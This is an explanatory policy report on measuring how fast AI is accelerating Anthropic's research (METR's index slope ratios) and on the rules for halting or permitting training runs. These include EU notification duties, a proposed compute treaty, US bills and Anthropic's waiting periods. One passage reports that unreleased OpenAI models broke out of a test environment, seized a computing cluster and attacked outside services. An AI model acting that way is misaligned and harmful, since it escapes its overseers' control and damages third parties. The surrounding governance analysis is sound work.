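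In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption probably matters because few models have solved the hardest tasks, and the further above the other tasks the index places them, the more points a model gains by solving them.

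According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes models from all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Brinsa also mentions a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025. That slow baseline makes the later pace look faster, so part of the 1.9 may be a recovery.

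METR based its overall conclusion on more than AECI. Most of the team judged, partly from non-public evidence, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. Other non-AI causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

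METR also thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. This gives some support to Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, which credited human research. At Anthropic's earliest breakpoint, the slope ratios from April and November are almost the same (1.86 and 1.9), so a rule based only on the slope would have treated the two cases alike, even though the likely cause had changed.

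Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

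This is better than an unexplained verdict because readers at least know which conclusions they must take on trust. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to weigh it. Publishing everything might therefore not have ended the disagreement.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review by METR staff, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers with less access have fewer secrets to leave out, but they could not have estimated the pace of progress from such a limited review.

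### Other lines through the same points

Some readers doubted that METR's data show one steady, faster pace. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways, including without trend lines, and argued that the lines made the pattern look clearer than it was. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time research takes, raised that ratio to 1.69.

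Telling these descriptions apart would take a long time. If the old pace was 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means 29.5 points a year and a ratio of 1.63 means 25.3. From the same starting point, the two lines are only about 2 points apart after six months and 4 after a year. But if the threshold is a ratio of 2, 1.9 nearly reaches it while 1.63 falls well short.

The measured trend also depends on which model family is included. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend was 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos models alone. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was partly using its Mythos models to train the others, which would let them catch up temporarily. A slope fitted to a period of catching up would overstate the long-run pace.

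The data rule out a single jump followed by no change of pace. Mowshowitz accepts that one could read the public models that way, but notes that the unreleased models don't fit. In his account, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. An outside monitor who had only the public models could therefore have reached a different conclusion from METR's about whether the acceleration was continuing.

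dprkay's own best guess is that METR is right about the current pace, but that the figure for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5. That is compatible with METR's wide range. It would also mean that a straight line is the wrong shape, because progress is still speeding up and any average over the year understates the latest pace. The same post allows that the whole pattern might be noise, given the size of the error bars. METR's evidence makes that unlikely but can't exclude a ratio barely above 1, since its lowest alternative estimate was 1.1.

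### Saturated benchmarks

Waiting for more models should make the estimate more reliable, but better models also saturate the benchmarks, which means that they solve nearly every question. In the formula behind ECI, if a model answers *n* equally difficult questions, each with a discrimination of 1, and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of its estimated ability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

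With 200 questions, the error is 0.14 units when the model gets half of them right and 0.51 when it gets 98% right. At 98%, the test would need nearly 13 times as many questions to be as precise as it is at 50%. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse, since a perfect model would also score 98% if 2% of the listed answers were wrong.

Anthropic already had this problem in April. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the score used to calculate the slope ratio had wide error bars. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the jump look larger or smaller. In its tests of AI research skills, the model passed the threshold representing four to eight hours of skilled human work on every task, and the 40-hour threshold on two of three. Anthropic had stopped reporting tasks with a maximum possible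 score because they no longer distinguished between recent models.

Benzinga (2026), a financial news site, reported that by August Anthropic had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR describes a similar trend in publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

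New benchmarks solve only part of the problem. Older models fail very hard tests almost completely, so these tests are a poor measure of how far apart those models are. The old trend then depends on one set of tests and the new trend on another, and the two sets are linked only by the few models that score neither near zero nor near 100% on both. An error in that link stretches or shrinks the recent part of the scale, which changes the slope ratio. dprkay adds that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which might make index scores follow straight lines even when progress does not.

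METR's time horizon has a related weakness, because it depends on estimates of how long people need for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizon after allowing for uncertainty in these times, including METR's rough estimates for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

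That is reassuring about long trends, because an error that affects all models equally does not change their slope. It is less reassuring about a recent change of pace, which depends on a few individual scores. ErnestScribbler also identified a bias he could not test. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would be wrong.

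An index can also leave out the ability that matters most. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's leading named model. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress at the old rate. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not train it in the general skills that the index measures. A threshold based on AECI would have barely registered the model most likely to speed up the next round of research.

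### From July's models to November's verdicts

Measurement and review can be slow even when a company cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August but covered models as they stood on July 15, and METR's work overlapped with the report's publication.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's report | 0 |
| August 12 | METR begins its assessment | 28 |
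| August 14 | Press coverage of the published report | 30 |
| October 29 | METR's period of access ends | 106 |
| First week of November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold | About 110 |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the report | 113 |

At a doubled pace of 31 points a year, a company gains nearly 10 points in 113 days. By then, the models METR's review covered were well behind the best ones, and Anthropic's staff had been using them throughout.

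Part of the delay came from how Anthropic worded its report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. In the private version, it said its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the public version didn't show how close the company was to its own limit.

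In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had said so in August, the warning would have come almost three months sooner.

An earlier review had taken about as long. In May, METR published its opinion of Anthropic's February report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed partly because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public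 report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Delay helped in that case because months of use by many people are a good test of whether a model can do something. It helps less with a gain threshold, because outsiders who can see that nobody has automated a whole field can't easily tell whether researchers inside a company are making discoveries twice as fast.

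### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's statement to investors implied that it had not yet met the threshold. Within days, Cotra concluded from the public version of the report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had taken no part in her employer's assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. She argued that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, so the doubtful 80% figure does not weaken her argument much.

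A stronger objection is that METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace as the baseline. If the average was about 15 points a year and the fastest sustained pace was 18, a current pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained pace. The slow period before late 2025 makes a gap between the two baselines more likely, and Anthropic has the data to settle whether there is one.

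Progress must also be twice as fast as it would be without AI, so a doubled pace is not enough if other causes contributed to the increase. Suppose the pace is now 2 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still be 1.2 times the old one because of the other causes, and 2 divided by 1.2 is only 1.67. At the same 80% share, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. METR's interval for the pace, 1.5 to 2.8, barely includes that figure. On this reading, Anthropic was probably still below the threshold in October. A larger AI share would change that conclusion, since a pace of 2 would be enough if AI explained all of the increase.

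Cotra's conclusion also assumes that AECI measures "aggregate AI capabilities", the quantity in Anthropic's policy. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, and Lorica says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If the abilities needed for messier work improved more slowly, aggregate progress did not double, even if progress on the index did.

The published evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by October, but Cotra is more confident than the evidence warrants. Later in November, Anthropic itself concluded that it had met the threshold. It based that conclusion on expected progress, so the conclusion didn't depend on the disputed past slopes.

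## What can be permitted or halted before and after training

A gain threshold matters only if someone can permit or stop something when it is crossed. Before training, a regulator or the developer's management can block the run or limit how capable the model will be. Afterwards, they can restrict the model's use or delete it.

### The decisions open at each moment

| Moment | Decision | What it can achieve | What it leaves open |
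|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Refuse the run | The model never exists | The developer keeps the recipe and the chips |
| Before | Shrink the run | A smaller expected gain | A better recipe may make up for the lost compute |
| Before | Delay the run | Time for security and safety work | Research continues, so the later run may use a better recipe |
| Before | Allow the run without a particular change | Removes that change's expected gain | Other changes may have much the same effect |
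| After | Restrict release | Keeps the model from the public, including criminals | Staff can still use it |
| After | Restrict internal use | Keeps the model from speeding up research | Research continues with the previous model |
| After | Tighten security | Makes theft harder | The gain itself is unaffected |
| After | Restrict further training | Prevents more gains from post-training | The model keeps its present abilities |
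| After | Restrict the successor | Keeps one jump from leading straight to another | The present model stays in use |
| After | Delete the weights | Removes the developer's copy | Stolen copies and the recipe survive |

A developer can bring a forecast within a threshold by shrinking the training run or by leaving out a planned change. Suppose a rule lets effective compute grow up to 20-fold from one model to the next. A developer plans to use 10 times the compute of its last model, plus an AI-suggested change with a compute multiplier of 3, so the forecast is 30-fold growth. Cutting the compute to 6.7 times the last model's lowers the forecast to about 20-fold. Leaving out the change instead lowers it to 10-fold.

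The developer would probably prefer the smaller run, which costs less and keeps the change. But that run complies only if the pilots measured the multiplier correctly. If the change is worth a factor of 5 at full size, the smaller run becomes a 33-fold increase, while the run without the change is still a 10-fold increase. The smaller run is easier to verify, though, because a regulator can calculate its size from the number of chips and the hours they ran, whereas checking that the change is absent requires reading the developer's training code.

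If a model has already found better training methods or written training data for its successor, deleting the model's weights will not stop the successor from benefiting.

### What changes once the model exists

A finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer can improve its security after a theft, but it can't get the copy back. If a company can't yet guard the model, refusing or delaying the training run is the only sure protection.

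A model can also do harm before it is released. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this.

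The same gap matters for a gain threshold, because staff may have used the model to build the next one by the time outsiders have measured the jump.

The cost of training is also sunk by then, which changes what the developer will accept. Suppose training costs $1 billion, and the model would earn $1.5 billion without restrictions but only $600 million with them. A developer that expects the restrictions won't start the run, because it would lose $400 million. If the restrictions come as a surprise after training, the developer will still release the model, since $600 million is better than nothing. It would accept quite strict conditions but strongly oppose deletion. A credible rule about release can therefore stop a run that no regulator has reviewed, provided the developer knows the rule in advance.

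Despite these disadvantages, waiting until the model is finished provides much better evidence. Evaluators can test the model for the ability that worries them, repeat the test, and try out the safeguards. They no longer have to guess what post-training will add, at least for the version they are testing.

### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act includes a notification duty that can apply before training starts. In the Act's current text, *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

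Companies reserve computing power well ahead of a large training run, so they usually know how much it will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask providers to estimate the total computation before the run begins. For a model with 250 billion parameters (*N*) and 10 trillion training tokens (*D*), the usual estimate of 6 × *N* × *D* gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵. If the company settles this plan on March 1 for a run in May, it has to notify the Commission by March 15. A company that expects to stay just below the threshold has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total. For example, reinforcement learning using 2 × 10²⁴ operations would take a model from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵.

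The provider doesn't need permission to train, but the Act requires evaluations, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity for models in this class. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, so it excludes the earlier pilot runs in which an AI agent might find a better method.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission then expects information about the model's actual or predicted abilities, including benchmark forecasts "based on scaling analyses". The provider bears the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't support the argument, because they don't make the model less capable. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

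The Commission has stronger powers over models already on the market. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

None of these provisions sets a threshold for capability gains. "High impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so the standard rises as fast as the field advances. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act is therefore probably poorly suited to controlling a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

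### A treaty to stop large runs

The strictest proposal would stop most of today's frontier development before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with anything like current methods as a threat to human survival. Their rules depend on the compute of the planned run:

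- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without approval.

Under the limits Scher and colleagues chose, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 that used about 6 × 10²³ operations, would have needed approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

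To enforce this, the coalition would locate and track AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore make an illegal run very slow, but it wouldn't prevent an unapproved run in the middle range.

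Limits on compute would not prevent better methods either. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained with a fixed amount of compute keep getting more capable, so they would also restrict research. For example, *Article VIII* of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on improvements to frontier training methods that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

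This would apply to AI-suggested changes at the earliest point, while an agent is still looking for them. It would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments on a small model in two days, and work on that scale could fit within the 16-chip allowance. Inspectors can find a large training run by counting chips, but they would have trouble telling a banned experiment from permitted work on a few machines.

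### Bills in the US Congress

The American proposals mostly concern models that already exist. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None is law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator could rely on tests of the real model instead of forecasts. But the requirement would not cover how the company's staff use the model before release. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which was better than its leading named model at substituting for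 the company's researchers, would not need approval as long as Anthropic kept it in-house.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a gain threshold because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator could apply such a limit to forecasts, finished models or both. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see pilot results and internal test scores that outsiders rarely get. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If ECI scores rise by 15 points a year, models would gain more than 22 points in that time, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

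### Anthropic's promises to pause or delay

In its 2025 policy, the company Anthropic once promised that if a model needed stronger security than was in place, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability. It would compare any new model with the earlier one during pretraining, and pause if the new one became as capable. As a last resort, it would delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure. But the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to create the same danger without similar safeguards.

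In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the company's unilateral commitments to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic believes that it leads in AI and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition greatly weakens the promise. A company with a long lead can wait without falling behind, but one that is only just ahead, or isn't sure whether it is ahead, has no obligation to. A sudden speedup in AI research could make that uncertainty worse, because companies don't know how good their competitors' unreleased models are.

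In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

### Amodei's measures of November 2026

The same essay, published on November 30, announced one measure before training and another after it. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed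 limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

Anthropic could make this decision without a precise forecast, because it only had to expect that the next model would need better protection than the company could yet provide. A rule that makes training conditional on safeguards can likewise use a rough forecast to set how strong those safeguards must be.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei recommends a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

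According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. The pause protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can still use the models for research after the 14 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much the waits would postpone superintelligence.

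| Measure | Until AI fully automates AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay has so little effect because research continues during it. If methods improve 3-fold a year, six weeks of research make the postponed run about 13% more efficient. The chips can also do other work, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic would use them for post-training. But the main purpose of the delay was to improve security before there was anything to steal. Whether it succeeded depends on what security improvements Anthropic has made by January, which the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure.

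A waiting period can cost a developer more time than its own length. Suppose AI does all the research, and a model's ability grows at a rate *k* when researchers always use the newest version. With a wait of τ days they use the version from τ days earlier, and the growth rate falls to the value of *r* that satisfies

$$r = k\,e^{-r\tau}$$

If ability doubles every 180 days without a wait, a 60-day wait lowers the growth rate by 17%. Three doublings then take about 655 days instead of 540, a delay of almost four months. A 14-day wait delays them by about four weeks. The effect is limited because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research carries on with a model that is only slightly worse.

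Both published estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to measure the gain and decide whether it is significant. A developer could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, unless the rule applied to their combined gain.

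Critics consider the 14 days far too short. In his first essay on the subject, earlier in the autumn, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't come close. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude models to reach its later stages, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

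The wait is also short compared with outside reviews. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models almost four months after the cut-off date, so even a 90-day wait would have ended first. Two weeks may be enough for Anthropic's own tests, but the wait ends then whatever the tests find. Anthropic would need a separate rule to keep the model out of research if the results were bad.

### Acting early or waiting for measurements

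People who want to intervene before training argue that intervening afterward may be too late. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and a jump that goes unnoticed for months can lead to another. Delaying a run is easy to reverse because the developer can start it later with a better recipe. Even an unreliable forecast may therefore justify a delay of months if the consequences of acting too late could be irreversible.

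Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. He doubts that companies are a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks a short delay just before the danger point would achieve little. He supports giving the government power to block training and releases, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is weak. He sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development. A cap limits the experiments that lead to better methods, without requiring anyone to predict what a particular model will be able to do.

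Those who prefer measured triggers reply that developers can't yet forecast reliably which large runs will produce a jump in ability, so an early limit strict enough to catch every dangerous run would also stop many harmless ones. The losses would include medical research and other benefits that never appear in a safety assessment. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would lead to many preventable deaths. A country or company that stops alone also lets less careful rivals get ahead. Scher and colleagues, who favour a global halt, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before China caught up.

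IFP offers a detailed version of this position in response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP finds good evidence that automation is advancing but much less evidence about how far it will speed up progress. When IFP wrote its report, Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup. Even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate if discoveries get harder or gains in mathematics and programming don't carry over to messier work.

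IFP therefore proposes an "if-then" rule. Policymakers would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Progress could still be much faster than it is today, but IFP aims to avoid something like a Mythos-sized jump every day.

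This has an advantage over refusing a run, because the company keeps earning money from its chips. But the money could pay for a larger run later, and the incentives would have to outweigh the value of faster research to a company in a close race. IFP wants CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, to develop guidelines for managing rapid gains, but it doesn't set the thresholds. It also recommends preparations such as more transparency and better ways to verify what companies do with their chips, and asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. If the threshold is based on measurements, they might have very little time.

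The disagreement depends largely on what would cause the first serious harm. If the cause would be public misuse, a regulator can wait for the finished model and test it before release. But a check at release comes too late to prevent theft, a model escaping its test environment, or research that becomes too fast to supervise. Protection against those dangers has to be in place before training ends, or at least before staff start using the model. A waiting period provides some of that protection, but it can't prevent theft during training.

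### Compute thresholds and algorithmic progress

Most rules that apply before training are based on compute, because it is the one important quantity that a regulator can know in advance. The objection is that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the EU's threshold, would in three years match a run of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ today, which is above it. Post-training makes the problem worse because it has greatly raised the mathematics scores that a model of a given size can reach.

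The objection is especially serious for a limit on AI-assisted gains, because an AI-suggested change with a multiplier of 3 makes the model better without adding any operations to the training run. A developer could keep its compute constant, let AI improve everything else, and never come near a compute threshold.

High compute doesn't guarantee broad ability. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained to transcribe speech with 10²⁴ operations isn't a general-purpose model, even though that is ten times the compute that normally indicates one. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

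Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators can use compute to choose which runs to examine, then judge those runs on other evidence. The EU does this by letting providers argue that their model is an exception. Frontier training also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than an idea. Thresholds can be updated too, and *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend them when necessary, for example to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

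Updating a compute threshold is difficult because two aims require opposite changes. As methods improve, a dangerous ability takes less compute, so a rule against that ability needs a lower threshold. But as companies build bigger models, a fixed threshold covers more models that are well behind the best, so a rule aimed only at the frontier needs a higher one.

The reply is convincing for deciding whom to inspect, since a company planning one of the world's largest training runs is worth a closer look whatever its methods. It is much less convincing for deciding how large a capability gain to allow. A regulator could convert the limit into effective compute, but it would then need the multipliers from the developer's pilot runs and could no longer check the number just by counting chips.

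## Combining forecasts, checks during training and final tests

A regulator can use a forecast to decide whether a training run may start, checks during training to correct some of the forecast's mistakes, and a test of the finished model to catch others before staff begin using it. How strict to be at each stage depends on how often the method used there is wrong and how serious each kind of error is.

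### Counting false halts and missed jumps

Take an invented example in which developers propose 100 training runs, 10 of which would exceed the gain threshold. The regulator's forecasts catch 70% of those 10 runs but wrongly flag 20% of the other 90. If the regulator stops every flagged run, the outcome is:

| | Would exceed the threshold | Would stay under it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and stopped | 7 | 18 (false halts) | 25 |
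| Permitted | 3 (missed jumps) | 72 | 75 |

The forecasts are correct for 79 of the 100 runs, while always predicting "no jump" would be correct for 90. Only 7 of the 25 halts prevent a jump. Still, 4% of the permitted runs exceed the threshold, compared with 10% if the regulator stopped nothing.

If AI systems make capability jumps more common, a forecasting method with the same error rates will cause fewer false halts but miss more jumps. For example, if 40 of the 100 runs would exceed the threshold, the method would catch 28 jumps, miss 12 and cause 12 false halts.

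### How large a safety margin should be

A regulator can reduce missed jumps by refusing runs whose forecasts are too close to the threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the threshold is a gain of 20 index points and the developer forecasts a gain of 14 with a standard error of 5. The threshold is 1.2 standard errors above the forecast, so if forecast errors follow a bell curve, the run has about a 12% chance of exceeding it.

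A rule that demands 95% confidence would refuse this run. The highest forecast it permits is

$$20 - 1.645 \times 5 \approx 11.8$$

The safety margin is the 8.2 points between that figure and the threshold. If better pilot runs cut the standard error to 2, the margin would shrink to 3.3 points and the developer could proceed with any forecast up to 16.7. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to run careful pilots, but also to overstate the precision of their forecasts.

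The 95% is a choice, and the costs of the two errors should determine it. If a missed jump is *k* times as costly as a false halt, and *p* is the chance that the run exceeds the threshold, permitting the run is the better bet when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+k}$$

| Cost of a missed jump, relative to a false halt | Highest acceptable chance of exceeding | Highest forecast permitted, in points |
|---|---|---|
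| Equal | 50% | 20.0 |
| 4 times | 20% | 15.8 |
| 9 times | 10% | 13.6 |
| 19 times | 5% | 11.8 |
| 99 times | 1% | 8.4 |

A regulator who insists on 95% confidence that a training run won't produce a capability jump is in effect treating a missed jump as 19 times as bad as a false halt. A regulator who thinks a missed jump is only five times as bad would permit a run with a 14% forecast chance of a jump.

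The harm from a needless halt or a missed jump depends on what happens next. If a halt only requires another, larger pilot, the delay might be a few weeks, and a wide margin is easy to justify. If it means abandoning the model, the margin should be narrower. A missed jump also does less damage when a later test can keep the model out of use, so a regulator with good final tests can be more lenient at the start. This reasoning doesn't apply to theft, because a model can be stolen before the final test.

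The bell curve probably understates the chance of exceeding the threshold, because post-training and late discoveries tend to raise the real gain above the forecast, and few surprises of similar size lower it. If a developer's forecasts are on average 3 points too low, the run with a forecast of 14 has a 27% chance of exceeding the threshold.

### Comparing a run with its forecast

Before training, the developer can predict the loss at many points in the run, then compare the real loss with this curve as training proceeds. Bu and colleagues' method predicted one model's loss to within 0.5% throughout training, which suggests how sensitive the comparison could be. For a model like Chinchilla, 0.5% of the loss is about 0.01. A loss that far below the curve near the end of training would mean that the recipe was about 1.3 times as efficient as the pilots had suggested, so the check could reveal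 an unexpected doubling of efficiency.

If the loss falls below the forecast curve, the pilot runs may have been misleading, or somebody may have changed the training recipe since the forecast. Either way, the developer needs a new forecast.

The developer can also test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and use their scores to forecast later ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, researchers at New York University automated this with a small neural network called NeuNeu, which they trained on the records of 144 training runs. NeuNeu takes in a new model's scores from the first 20% of its run and forecasts the scores for the other 80%. It also takes in the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text, because these separate probabilities preserve detail that the average loss hides.

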